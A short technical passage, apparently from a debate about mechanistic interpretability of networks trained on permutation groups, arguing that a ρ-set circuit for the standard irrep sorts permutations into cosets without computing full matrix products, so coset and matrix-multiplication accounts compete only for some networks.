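Some claims in the dispute still conflict. A ρ-set circuit for the standard irrep with a constant vector a sorts permutations into cosets but can't compute the full matrix product, so GCR's second step is false for this circuit at any level of description. Cosets and matrix multiplication are therefore rival explanations for some networks but not for others.
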